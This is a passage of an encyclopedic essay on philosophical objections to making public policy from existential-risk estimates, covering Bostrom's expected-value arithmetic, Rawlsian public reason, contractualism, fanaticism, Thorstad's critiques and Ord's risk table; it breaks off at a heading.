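# The "statisticians' ethics" objection to making policy from estimates of existential risk

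## What the objection says and the ideas it relies on

The "statisticians' ethics" objection is a group of arguments against basing public policy on estimates of existential risk, the risk that humanity will die out or permanently and drastically lose its potential for a good future. Some philosophers and policy researchers hold that governments should give great weight to even a small chance of such a disaster, because humanity would lose so much. Critics reply that nobody knows the probabilities, that multiplying them by vast stakes is bad ethics, or that a democracy may not coerce its citizens because of a forecast they have good reason to doubt. The label covers all of these replies because they all object to deciding by calculation what a government may do to people.

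Suppose a panel of experts tells a government that a new industrial process has a one in a thousand chance of killing everyone on Earth this century. No such disaster has ever happened, and the experts reached their figure by informed judgement. The government bans the process. A firm loses its investment, its workers lose their jobs, and patients go without a cheaper drug they would otherwise have had. May the government impose these losses on them?

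### What makes a risk existential

Most of the literature starts from a definition in *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002), where the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a risk existential if the bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He sorted risks by how many people they affect and how severely, and counted only those that are both global and terminal as existential. He classed genocide as terminal for its victims but local, and a conventional world war as global but endurable, because humanity could recover from it.

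Eleven years later Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, divided these risks into four classes. Humanity might go extinct early. It might survive but never reach technological maturity, by which he means close to the greatest possible productivity and control over nature. It might reach maturity in a dismal form that it cannot repair, or reach it in good shape but later ruin its prospects. Whether humanity has gone extinct is a fairly plain matter of fact, but judging whether it has wasted its future requires some view of what a good future would be. Bostrom accepts this. He uses the word "desirable" to describe development in his 2013 definition, and he writes that the seriousness of any risk depends on a standard of value. So two experts who agree about every physical fact could still give a government different figures for "existential risk".

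Global catastrophic risk is the wider class of risks of serious worldwide harm, including harms that humanity would survive, such as a severe pandemic. The difference affects the quality of the estimates, because wars and pandemics have happened often enough to leave records, while human extinction has never happened.

### Expected value and Parfit's comparison

Critics object to a calculation of expected value, which multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Suppose a lottery ticket costs £3 and gives one chance in a hundred of winning £500. The expected value of the prize is 0.01 × £500, or £5, so the ticket looks like a good buy. Someone who buys a hundred tickets for independent draws has about a 63 per cent chance of winning at least once, and the more tickets she buys, the closer her average winnings tend to get to £5 a ticket.

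If the odds are instead one in a million and the prize is £5 million, the expected value of a ticket is still £5. But a person who buys a hundred of these tickets has about a one in ten thousand chance of winning, and will almost certainly lose £300.

Long-run averages give the buyer of the first ticket a reason to trust the sum. Humanity can go extinct only once, so a defender of expected value needs another reason. The usual one is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that anyone whose preferences between gambles meet certain consistency conditions will act as if maximising an expected value. This gives the defender less support than it seems to, because the theorem leaves open how much a person values each outcome. It therefore does not establish that a billion deaths are a thousand times as bad as a million.

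In the case of the ban, a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths, and a government that reasons this way will accept a good deal of unemployment to prevent them. This calculation counts only people alive today. Longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, adds people who do not yet exist, and strong longtermism makes the long-run future the most important consideration in our most important choices. Greaves writes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that the possible catastrophes are so large that even a tiny cut in their probability could plausibly have very high expected value. Bostrom made the best-known attempt to put a figure on that value, for a small cut in extinction risk.

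The intuition behind it comes from Derek Parfit, a British moral philosopher. In *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, the hosts credit his writing with motivating the modern existential risk movement. In a 1984 passage that Bostrom quotes, Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and one that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before, and Parfit asked which of the two differences is greater. He thought most people would pick the difference between peace and the war that kills 99 per cent. Parfit thought the difference between 99 and 100 per cent was very much greater, because the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so if some people survived, most of human history might still be to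 come.

With today's population of about eight billion, the first step kills some 7.9 billion people and the second kills 80 million more. Counting only deaths, the first step is 99 times as bad, which supports the majority view. Parfit's ranking is right only if the loss of a future counts heavily. The simplest way to justify that is to assume, as Bostrom does for the purposes of his argument, that a life has the same value whenever it occurs and whether or not the person already exists. Many people reject that assumption. They think it is terrible to kill someone but not wrong at all to leave someone unborn. They can still care about the end of humanity, for the sake of its art or its unfinished projects, but those reasons don't grow in proportion to the number of future lives lost.

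Parfit was also ranking outcomes in that passage. He gave no probabilities and did not discuss what a state may do to prevent the worst one. But in 2002 Bostrom argued that humanity must act in advance, and accept the moral and economic sacrifices involved, because it cannot learn by trial and error from a disaster that leaves no survivors. He added that respect for national sovereignty is not a legitimate excuse for failing to act against a major existential risk.

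### Where the probability comes from

A probability like one in a thousand can be a frequency. An insurer knows roughly how many houses burn down each year because thousands of them do. The hard part is choosing the reference class, the set of past events to count, such as those involving all houses or only old wooden ones. A probability can also come from a physical model, which scientists use to work out from known laws how likely an event is, whether or not anyone has observed it. Bostrom uses both frequencies and physical models for asteroids, supervolcanoes and gamma-ray bursts, and concludes that the chance of any of them ending humanity within a century or so is extremely small.

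Estimates of all other risks rest on judgement. Bostrom concedes that most of the existential risk of the coming century may lie in speculative scenarios for which no rigorous statistical or scientific method yields a precise probability. Estimates for these scenarios are subjective probabilities, which express how strongly someone believes something. In 2002 Bostrom used the term to mean the best estimate currently available. By 2013 he had raised the standard to the credence that an ideally reasonable observer would have, given current evidence. An expert panel can supply only the first kind of estimate, but a government that bans something on the panel's word is treating it as the second.

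Economists often measure a person's subjective probability by asking what odds she would accept in a bet. That fails here because, as Bostrom remarks, nobody could collect on human extinction. Events can't do much to correct the estimate either. Bostrom reports that President Kennedy at one point put the chance of nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union at between one in three and even. He also reports that von Neumann, who helped to design early American nuclear strategy, reportedly thought it absolutely certain that war would come and kill everyone. Both men were very well informed. The absence of such a war so far is evidence against von Neumann's view, but it doesn't show whether Kennedy was right, because we could have seen the same outcome if the chance of war was 40 per cent and we were lucky, or if the danger was always slight.

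Better methods help somewhat. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* calls quantifying these risks speculative, but notes that conservation biologists have improved how they question experts and that intelligence analysts have forecast events with a high degree of success. The analysts' success is less encouraging for extinction forecasts, because analysts can improve by checking their forecasts against what happened, which forecasters of extinction can't do. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, draws the older distinction between risk, where the odds are known, and uncertainty, where they are not. He discusses a model in which several layers of protection stand between humanity and an AI catastrophe, and argues that someone with no evidence either way should assign disaster a higher probability than first appears, because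 of how the layers relate to one another. Without data, the estimate depends on the structure of the model.

Bostrom replies that ignorance is no protection. If you cannot tell whether a cave holds a hungry lion, the cave is unsafe for you, even if it turns out to be empty. He is surely right that a risk can be hard to quantify without being negligible. But the cave is an easy case, because people lose nothing by walking past it and know a fair amount about lions and where they sleep. The ban means giving up a good deal to guard against a danger nobody has encountered.

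### Public reason

Some critics would object to the ban even if the experts had the number right. Their argument draws on the American political philosopher John Rawls, who set out his account of public reason in *Political Liberalism* (1993). Rawls observed that free people who think carefully still disagree about religion and what makes a life good, yet the state holds power over all of them. He argued that this power is legitimate only when those who use it can justify it by reasons they may sincerely expect other citizens, as free and equal persons, to accept. A law that rests on one church's scripture fails this test even if the scripture is true.

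Rawls's requirement covers facts as well as values. He asks citizens to argue from beliefs and ways of reasoning that common sense already accepts, and from the methods and conclusions of science where these are not controversial. He gave elaborate economic theories as an example of what to leave out while they are in dispute. Nobody can reasonably reject the value behind the ban, which is the protection of people's lives, but the figure of one in a thousand is controversial if other competent experts say one in a million.

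This argument is less decisive than critics may want. Rawls applied the requirement to constitutional essentials and questions of basic justice, and an industrial regulation may be neither. He also left open whose disagreement makes a claim controversial. The claim that the process is safe may be as contested as the claim that it is dangerous. A government that permits the process exposes everyone to whatever danger there is, and most of them never agreed to that either. Whether the argument therefore applies equally to permitting and forbidding the process depends on whether permitting a risk needs the same kind of justification as forbidding an activity.

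### Three objections that can stand alone

The reliability, moral and public-reason objections are separate, but they often appear together, and people who answer one sometimes write as if they had answered all three.

The reliability objection is the claim that probabilities of unprecedented catastrophes are too poorly grounded to guide policy. It applies even if every citizen accepts expected value as the right guide and has voted to follow it. The moral and public-reason objections then have little force, but the ban may still be a blunder. The process carries eight million expected deaths if the probability is one in a thousand, and eight thousand if it is one in a million. If the panel cannot tell which of these is closer to the truth, the government cannot rely on its calculation to decide what to do.

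Even if the probability were well established and everyone accepted it, the moral objection would remain, because it concerns adding up small chances of harm across many people. A person can reasonably complain about a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, and that complaint may well outweigh someone else's about losing a job. At one in a billion, nobody has much of a complaint, yet the total can still be made as large as you like by counting enough possible future people. A rule with no limit on the stakes leads to what decision theorists call fanaticism, a preference for a tiny chance of a great enough good over any certain, modest one. Critics take this as a sign that the total is the wrong thing to consider. Defenders answer that ignoring small chances altogether also has odd results, since many small risks can add up to a large one.

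Finally, the public-reason objection applies even if the figure is correct and the ethics are sound, because on Rawls's view being right does not entitle anyone to coerce people who could reasonably disagree. It also differs from the reliability objection, since a whole society can share a mistaken estimate, and a well-founded estimate can be bitterly disputed. Some critics have a looser worry that forecasts of doom crowd out democratic argument about everything else. Jecker (2024) argues along these lines that the headline-grabbing nature of existential risk diverts attention.

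The objections apply more strongly to some policies than to others. A charity that pays for research into asteroid detection coerces nobody, so the objection based on Rawls does not apply to it. The moral objection is much weaker against a ministry that counts only people now alive. Both must still explain where their risk estimates came from.

### *Calamity Theory*

*Calamity Theory* (Woods and Schuster, 2021), an early attack on the field, touches on all of this without separating it. The book describes the study of existential risk as a curious mix of utilitarian ethics (which judges acts by the total well-being they produce), statistical risk analysis, and advocacy for a future in which technology carries people beyond the human condition. Woods and Schuster are scholars of literature and the environment, and they read Bostrom's papers partly for their style.

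Most critics say that the field calculates too much, but Woods and Schuster say that it relies on the authority of calculation without doing any. In the chapter "Endgame Philosophy", they point to Bostrom's 2002 list of ways in which humanity might come to a sudden end. He ranked the entries roughly by likelihood, from the misuse of nanotechnology down to runaway global warming, but gave no figures. Woods and Schuster call this a "rhetoric of probability" and argue in their next chapter, "Probability and Speculation", that the probabilities are used to prompt speculation and nobody calculates them. Bostrom had said that he meant the ranking as a basis for discussion, which answers part of the charge. But a ranked list still looks like a finding, and a minister is unlikely to read the caveat.

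Woods and Schuster also object to the definition of existential risk. It covers only the ruin of all humanity, so it leaves out genocide and colonial conquest, and Bostrom wrote that the worst catastrophes of the past are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". They find this callous. Bostrom is more careful elsewhere in the same pages, where he says that an endurable risk may be neither acceptable nor minor. But Woods and Schuster are right that a definition has moral consequences when it decides which risks get money and attention first, whatever its author says about the others.

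Schuster and Woods would replace it with participation. In The Good Robot's podcast interview *Transhumanism and Existential Risk with Josh Schuster and Derek Woods*, Schuster recalls a lecture in which a well-known scholar of existential risk proposed studying how to make volcanoes erupt on command to cool the planet. He says many of those volcanoes are on islands where Indigenous people live, and that he heard nothing in the lecture about asking them. *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, the third chapter of their book, calls for "new forms of democracy and participation" and for collective decisions on a planetary scale, but acknowledges that no one has yet worked out what these would look like. A government deciding on a ban would therefore still have no test to apply. Rawls offers one, but applying it would lead to an argument over which forecasts count as controversial.

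## Bostrom's calculation of what a small cut in extinction risk is worth

In 2013 Bostrom estimated how much good it would do to make human extinction very slightly less likely. Following Parfit, he assumed that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years. He also assumed that at least a billion people could live on it at a time. That gives 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each.

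Suppose a policy lowers the probability of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, which is one in a hundred million (10⁻⁸). Multiplying this by 10¹⁶ lives gives 10⁸, or a hundred million, expected lives, which Bostrom describes as "at least a hundred times the value of a million human lives". On his arithmetic, a government that had to choose between this policy and saving a million people for certain would do a hundred times as much good by choosing the policy.

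This is the most conservative of his estimates, because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers. When he includes both, his lower bound rises to 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. He then assumes that this figure has only a 1 per cent chance of being right, and that the cut in risk is only one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point. He writes that even this cut is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10²⁰ lives, but his figures multiply out to 10³⁰. The error doesn't weaken his argument, since either number is far larger than anything a government could achieve by other means, but it is a little worrying that a calculation can be wrong by a factor of ten billion without changing the conclusion.

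Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, make a similar but more cautious calculation, using the expected number of future people where Bostrom uses the number who could live. They suppose that humanity has a 0.1 per cent chance of lasting a billion years, with ten billion people in each century, which gives 10¹⁴ expected future people. They borrow an estimate that a $20 billion asteroid defence could halve the chance of an extinction-level impact this century, from one in a million to one in two million. That cut is worth 50 million expected lives, at $400 each. They say the best health charities save about four lives for £10,000.

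### Maxipok

Bostrom turns the calculation into a rule he calls maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He offers it as a rule of thumb, because there are clearly moral ends other than preventing catastrophe, and he limits it to occasions when we act out of impersonal concern for humankind as a whole. He also distinguishes it from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. We can never remove existential risk completely, so the worst case is always the end of the world, and under maximin we should all just enjoy ourselves while we can.

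The limits matter less than they seem to. A donor choosing between charities may act out of impersonal concern, and a government ideally does too. Bostrom opens the article with a list of policy implications, one of which is that there is a moral case for ranking the reduction of existential risk strictly above every other global public good.

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, rejects maxipok on longtermist grounds. Its example is a future in which small terrorist groups have bioweapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1 per cent to zero, but it would also be more authoritarian and less diverse, and would make civilisation 5 per cent less valuable at every later time. Maxipok favours forming the government, even though, if we value the freer future at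 100 and ignore other risks, the expected value is 95 with the government and 99 without it.

Bostrom could answer that likely futures are either very good or very bad, with little in between. Many civilisations that start out well enough might keep improving until they are close to the best possible, so a 5 per cent loss would not last. The essay's reply is that a dictator who controlled the world for ever could aim at almost anything, and might never care to find out what is good. That seems right, and it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use maxipok in government. A measure strong enough to remove a risk of extinction may well be strong enough to change political life permanently, and maxipok gives no weight to that change unless it is itself a catastrophe.

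### Present suffering and possible people

Woods and Schuster's complaint about the "mere ripples" passage applies to the 2013 article too. In that article, Bostrom prints a graph of world population over the last century and points out that the two world wars, the Spanish flu and the Holocaust scarcely show on it. He calls these events horrible and uses the graph to explain how much worse extinction would be, but he then uses the comparison to set priorities. Greaves and colleagues state the consequence openly when they write that whatever good we expect to do in the short run "should not weigh heavily" in our choices.

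A defender can say that any ranking makes the lower item look small, and that a hospital isn't callous when it treats a heart attack before a broken wrist. But the patient with the broken wrist expects to see a doctor eventually. With 10¹⁶ future people at stake, there will always be a little more existential risk to remove, so the people who are suffering now may never be helped.

Other critics deny that those future people belong in the sum. Many of us share what philosophers call the intuition of neutrality, that it matters how well people's lives go but not how many people there are. On this view, nobody suffers a loss by never being born, so we don't owe it to possible people to create them. In *The New Moral Mathematics* (2022), a critique of MacAskill's work, the philosopher Kieran Setiya traces longtermists' alarm about extinction to their belief that an extra person with a good enough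 life always makes the world better, other things equal. Bostrom's figure is far smaller without that belief. If we count only the eight billion people now alive, a cut of 10⁻⁸ in extinction risk saves 80 expected lives.

Greaves and colleagues accept that the case for preventing extinction depends on this question. They say that people who care about improving lives, but not about creating good ones, might not think extinction so bad, and might even think it good. That last possibility is a problem for Setiya's side, because most people who see no gain in creating a happy life do think it wrong to create a miserable one. If happy future lives add no value and miserable ones subtract it, any realistic future looks worse than none. Someone who holds both views needs some other reason to want humanity to survive.

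### Adding up small chances

Even if future people do have claims on us, it may be wrong to add those claims together. Contractualism, a moral theory that the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed, holds that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any set of principles that allowed it. Contractualists usually compare objections one person at a time. In Bostrom's example, each of the million people faces certain death if the government chooses the cut in extinction risk, while the cut would raise the chance of living of each person on the other side by only one in a hundred million. Each of those people has a far weaker claim than someone about to die, so on this view the government should save the million, however many people are on the other side.

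Emma Curran makes this kind of case in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* (2022). She argues that future people typically have only very weak claims to our help in preventing catastrophes, whether we judge those claims by people's prospects beforehand or by how things turn out.

Governments add up small chances all the time, though, and it is hard to see how they could stop. Suppose chlorinating a city's water lowers each resident's risk of death this year by one in 100,000. In a city of ten million, that saves a hundred people, and nobody thinks the benefit is too small to bother with. Contractualists can approve of this because the burden on each resident is small. In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), Johann Frick defends judging a policy by the prospects it gives each person in advance. On this view, a vaccination programme that will foreseeably kill a few children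 can be acceptable, as long as it improves every child's prospects. Adding up small chances becomes a problem when some people must bear a heavy loss to give others a minute chance of a benefit.

So the objection depends on the size of the cut and on who bears the burden of achieving it. If a programme would lower everyone's risk of death by one in a hundred, each living person has a substantial claim to it, and the case for it doesn't need to appeal to the unborn. Shulman and Thornley's proposal to use ordinary cost-benefit analysis rests on similar thinking. Contractualism counts against Bostrom mainly when the chances are tiny and the value of the cut comes entirely from the number of possible future people.

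Greaves and colleagues address an argument to people who don't think we must always do the most good. You needn't spoil your clothes wading into a pond for a child's football, but you must wade in if the child is drowning. They infer that we are required to do what is best when it is much better than the alternatives and the personal sacrifice is comparatively small. This may persuade a donor, but it is much less useful to a government, which would mostly be imposing the sacrifices on other people.

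### Crary on what the method hides

In *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Alice Crary argues that critics who dispute the sums have already conceded too much, because they accept the longtermist assumption that we can observe and compare well-being from an abstract "point of view of the universe". In her view, injustice is invisible from there. To understand why a group of people is suffering, you need to know its history and how social institutions keep reproducing the harm, and an account of total well-being contains neither. She therefore thinks the question of whether more happy people would make the world better is incoherent, and wants philosophers to drop it instead of trying to answer it.

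Crary's main example is climate change. MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord rank warming below AI and engineered pathogens because they think it probably could not cause extinction. Crary finds it monstrous to ask whether warming will "only" kill billions. She also thinks the ranking draws attention away from people who are already dying or losing their homes, many of them from racialised and Indigenous groups. She warns that if cutting extinction risk by a fraction of a percentage point is worth so much, doing so would seem to justify almost any means, although she grants that not all longtermists contemplate extreme measures.

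Crary argues persuasively that officials who spend their time ranking risks by their chance of killing everyone will learn little about who lives on a flood plain and why. She is less convincing when she dismisses such comparisons altogether. A finance ministry that has to divide money between flood defences and asteroid detection is already comparing a likely but limited harm with an unlikely one that could kill everyone. It may do this badly if it ignores history and justice, but it has to make the comparison, and Crary doesn't explain how to make it better.

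### Fanaticism

Bostrom's larger numbers lead to fanaticism. He suggests that one might argue that even the tiniest reduction of existential risk has a higher expected value than saving a billion lives for certain. Most people would take this as proof that the reasoning has gone wrong, but it is surprisingly hard to say where.

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas set out the difficulty in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2021), and Hayden Wilkinson adapts their argument in *How to neglect the long term* (2023). The argument compares a future that is certain to be great with a gamble that gives a 99.9 per cent chance of a future vastly better for everyone in it and a 0.1 per cent chance of one that is merely all right. The gamble looks better, because we can make the improvement as large as we like. It also looks like an improvement to take another 0.1 percentage points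 off the chance of success and make the better future vastly better again. After 999 steps in all, we have a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fantastic future and a 99.9 per cent chance of a mediocre one. If every step was an improvement, this gamble is better than the certainty we started with, and by taking smaller steps we can make the final chance as small as we like.

There are two ways to avoid this result. We can say that at some point a tiny extra risk stops being worth taking, however large the gain. Wilkinson calls this view timidity and finds it absurd. Or we can deny that betterness is transitive, so that a long series of improvements may leave us worse off. In an earlier paper, *In Defence of Fanaticism*, Wilkinson concluded that fanaticism is easier to accept than what we would have to believe to reject it.

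*Beyond Existential Risk* discusses a version of timidity that seems fairly natural, on which there is a limit to how good a future can be. The essay considers a world where a hundred billion people live happily and freely, on a restored Earth or beyond it. It reports the intuition that no future could be good enough to justify giving up that world for a gamble with a 99.9 per cent risk of painless extinction. If value levels off somewhere near such a world, Bostrom's 10⁵² lives are worth little more than a few hundred billion good ones, and very small probabilities no longer dominate.

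But if extra happy lives add less and less value as the total approaches a ceiling, then how much good we do by saving people today depends on how many happy people have already lived. We might have to find out how well life went in ancient Egypt before deciding on a policy. Wilkinson uses this old example to argue against any theory on which events we cannot affect change the ranking of our options.

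So both sides have to accept something odd. Timidity seems easier for a government to accept, since no finance ministry will ever face an offer of unlimited well-being. But a minister who refuses to let a one-in-a-hundred-million chance decide a budget should admit that she has no general theory of when a chance is too small to count.

### Whether rejecting utilitarianism is enough

Wilkinson argues that critics cannot escape longtermism merely by rejecting utilitarianism, expected value, or the belief that extra happy people make the world better, though many hope to. This is because philosophers have derived longtermist conclusions from theories that give weight to average well-being or equality, and from theories that allow for risk aversion. He also argues that anyone who rejects longtermism on purely moral grounds, whatever the facts, has to give up some very plausible principles.

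One of his arguments uses an example with only a few people. Ann is alive now, and two others will live later. If we favour the present, Ann has a great life, and the two later people, Ben and Cal, have lives that are merely all right. If we favour the future, Ann's life is merely all right. Our choice also changes who meets whom and when they have children, so two different people, Dee and Eve, are born instead of Ben and Cal, and both have great lives. Critics can say that favouring the present is no worse, because Ann gains and nobody loses. Dee and Eve would never have existed, and Ben and Cal have lives worth living that they would not otherwise have had.

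In a third possible outcome, Ann and Ben have great lives and Cal's is merely all right. This is better than favouring the present, because Ben gains and nobody loses. It has the same mix of lives as the outcome in which we favour the future, so those two outcomes are equally good unless it matters who has the great lives. Favouring the future is therefore better than favouring the present. A critic who rejects this conclusion must say that it matters who has the great lives, that an outcome can be better for someone and worse for nobody without being better, or that betterness is not transitive.

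This is a good argument, but it does not establish everything Bostrom needs. Wilkinson defends a claim about which outcomes are better, and he says it does not follow that we ought to bring them about, let alone by any means necessary. Contractualists can therefore agree with him and still object to burdening some people for a minute cut in risk. The argument about Ann concerns making future lives better. He extends it to cases where the future population also grows by adding the premise that one more extremely happy person does not turn an improvement into a change for the worse. Someone who believes in neutrality can accept that premise and still think that the 10¹⁶ lives add no value.

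Wilkinson concludes that the more promising way to reject longtermism is to dispute the facts about what we can achieve.

### Thorstad's value model

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad accepts Bostrom's ethical assumptions, including the value of future lives and the use of expected value, but argues that the gain from cutting extinction risk is usually far smaller than Bostrom supposes. He begins with a simple model taken from Ord. In this model, every century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r, and nothing of value happens after extinction.

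If humanity survives this century, we get this century's value v. If the risk of extinction is r per century, we also have a 1 − r chance of getting the next century, a (1 − r)² chance of getting the one after that, and so on. The sum v + v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … is v/r. Surviving this century is therefore worth five centuries of human life if the risk is 20 per cent per century, and a thousand centuries if it is 0.1 per cent.

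If this century's risk falls by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and all later risks stay the same, the chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Multiplying this by the value of surviving, v/r, gives a gain of f × v, which does not depend on the level of risk r.

A 1 per cent cut in a 20 per cent risk raises the chance of survival from 80 to 80.2 per cent, a gain worth 0.002 × 5v, or 0.01v. The same cut in a 2 per cent risk raises it from 98 to 98.02 per cent, a gain worth 0.0002 × 50v, which is also 0.01v. In both cases the gain is a hundredth of a century, or one year of everyone's life. Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth only v.

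A hundredth of a century is still worth a hundred million lives if a century contains ten billion, so a government can't use Thorstad's model to justify ignoring extinction. But in that model, Bostrom's tiny cut is worth far less than the hundred million lives he calculated. Taking 10⁻⁸ off a 20 per cent risk adds 10⁻⁸ to the chance of a future worth five centuries, which comes to 50 lives at Bostrom's figure of a billion people per century. Counting only the people now alive gives a similar figure.

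On this model, a high estimate of extinction risk makes a cut of a given number of percentage points less valuable, because a humanity that survives this century will probably not last much longer. This is an odd result for people who are alarmed about extinction, such as those who accept Ord's estimate of a one-in-six risk this century. Thorstad tries several ways to restore the astronomical values, but they return mainly when the estimated risk is already fairly low. If the value of each century grows in step with time, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth half a century when the risk is 20 per cent, and 50 centuries when it is 0.2 per cent. If value grows with the square of time, the figures are 4.5 and 49,950 centuries. Cutting the risk by a tenth in this and every future century, starting from 20 per cent, would gain only five-ninths of a century.

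### Three mistakes

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that the large numbers come from applying Bostrom's cut of 10⁻⁸ to the cumulative risk over the whole billion years, which makes the cut far more demanding than it sounds. For humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting ten million centuries at a constant risk, the risk in each century would have to stay below about two in a million, roughly a hundred thousand times lower than a risk of 20 per cent. No policy that we adopt now could plausibly do this, because most of the risk lies in centuries that we do not control. If our generation runs a one-in-ten risk, about a hundred thousand generations would have to face no risk at all to bring the average down to one in a million.

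Another mistake is to ignore background risk. In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost per year of life saved if spending $250 billion on biosecurity lowered the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1 per cent. Their most favourable figure was 12.5 cents. They assumed that, without such a catastrophe, ten billion people would go on living for a million years. But if humanity escapes a plague, it may still die in a nuclear war. When Thorstad includes a total risk of 20 per cent a century, the cost rises to $50, and if the spending lowers biological risk only in our own century, it rises to $250. He estimates that the best health charities can save a year of life for about $100.

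The remaining mistake is that Bostrom uses the number of people the Earth could support instead of a demographic forecast of how many there will be. Birth rates have fallen below replacement in most rich countries, and many others are following. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which births settle at 1.66 per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. With 30 billion future people instead of 10¹⁶, Bostrom's cut in risk is worth 300 lives.

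This last correction is the least secure, because assuming a fixed birth rate for thousands of years is as bold an extrapolation as Bostrom's, and Thorstad invites readers to doubt it. He also tests a far more optimistic model, Christian Tarsney's, in which humanity spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light. Tarsney found that spending on extinction risk beats spending on health as long as the risk of extinction stays below about 1.3 per cent a century. If each colony needs a thousand years to mature before sending out settlers, that limit drops to about 0.15 per cent.

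Population also matters for policy because, if few people will be born on current trends, raising the birth rate could do far more good by Bostrom's own standard than preventing extinction. Few people who find his calculation moving would be happy for a government to use it to tell women to have more children.

### The time of perils

Bostrom's calculation is much closer to the truth if the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that a civilisation may pass through a "time of perils", when it has gained the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control that power. If risk falls to a very low level after this period and stays there, surviving this century gives us a good chance of an immensely long future.

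The effect depends heavily on how long the perils last and how safe the world becomes afterwards. The table gives Thorstad's figures for the gain, in centuries of human life, from cutting this century's risk by a tenth when the risk during the perils is 20 per cent a century.

| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
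|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

*High risk, low reward* explains the pattern with a comparison. If you have a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of this weekend, but would have a long, happy life afterwards, you should spend heavily on staying alive. If the same daily danger lasts a year, you will almost certainly die whatever you do, so you might as well enjoy the time you have.

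Such a large and early fall in risk needs an explanation. People who think that risk is high today usually blame new technology, and there will be more technology later. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, and Thorstad considers how much that could reduce the risk. If humanity became perfectly united, each nation would care about everyone's safety as much as its own. But several nations already contain a twentieth or more of the world's people, so unity would make them care at most twenty times as much about extinction, and risk needs to fall by a much larger factor than that.

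Thorstad takes more seriously an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner. As societies get richer, further consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they should spend more of their income on safety. Under certain conditions, this drives risk towards zero. Thorstad objects that the danger in Aschenbrenner's model comes from consumption, while people who fear extinction mostly worry about technology. He adds that safety technology can itself be dangerous, since a system that can deflect asteroids away from the Earth can also deflect them towards it. The result also holds only if societies spend the best possible amount on safety, and every nation would rather let others pay.

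Thorstad sets aside another argument, that advanced AI might end the perils by giving a single authority the power to manage every risk. This omission is significant because the proposal is one of the few that might lower risk as quickly and permanently as the hypothesis requires. But *Beyond Existential Risk* counts a permanent authority of this kind among the things that could make the future worse.

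Wilkinson thinks that the philosopher Chappell has answered Thorstad persuasively. One possible reply is that the time of perils can yield a large number even if you think it is very unlikely. Suppose you are 99 per cent sure that the risk will stay at 20 per cent a century for ever, and see a 1 per cent chance that it will fall after two centuries to one in a million a century. If you were certain of the safe future, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth about 16,000 centuries. At 1 per cent it is still worth about 160, and almost all of that comes from the unlikely scenario.

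Thorstad's evidence against the time of perils does not make it unreasonable to give that hypothesis a probability of 1 per cent, so the arithmetic of this reply is hard to fault. But a government relying on Bostrom's figure would then be asking people to make sacrifices now for a future it thinks is very unlikely, because that future would be so large, and anyone who already objects to fanaticism will object to this too.

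## Ord's estimate of a one-in-six risk this century

Many of Thorstad's examples use a risk of 20 per cent a century, which is close to the best-known estimate of how much danger humanity is in. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. These are the main entries in his table:

| Source of risk | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
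|---|---|
| All natural risks together | 1 in 10,000 |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| Total | 1 in 6 |

Ord repeated the figures for climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and AI in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk he gave in February 2024. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a post by a researcher working with Convergence Analysis, discusses most of the others. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe within 100 years* (2020) gives the figure for natural risks. "Unaligned" AI is, roughly, AI whose goals conflict with ours. The "other" human-made risks are permanent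 dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments.

The entries add up to about 19 per cent, a little more than one in six. AI, engineered pandemics, and the "unforeseen" and "other" categories make up about 98 per cent of that sum, and all of these are dangers with little or no history.

### How Ord reached the figures

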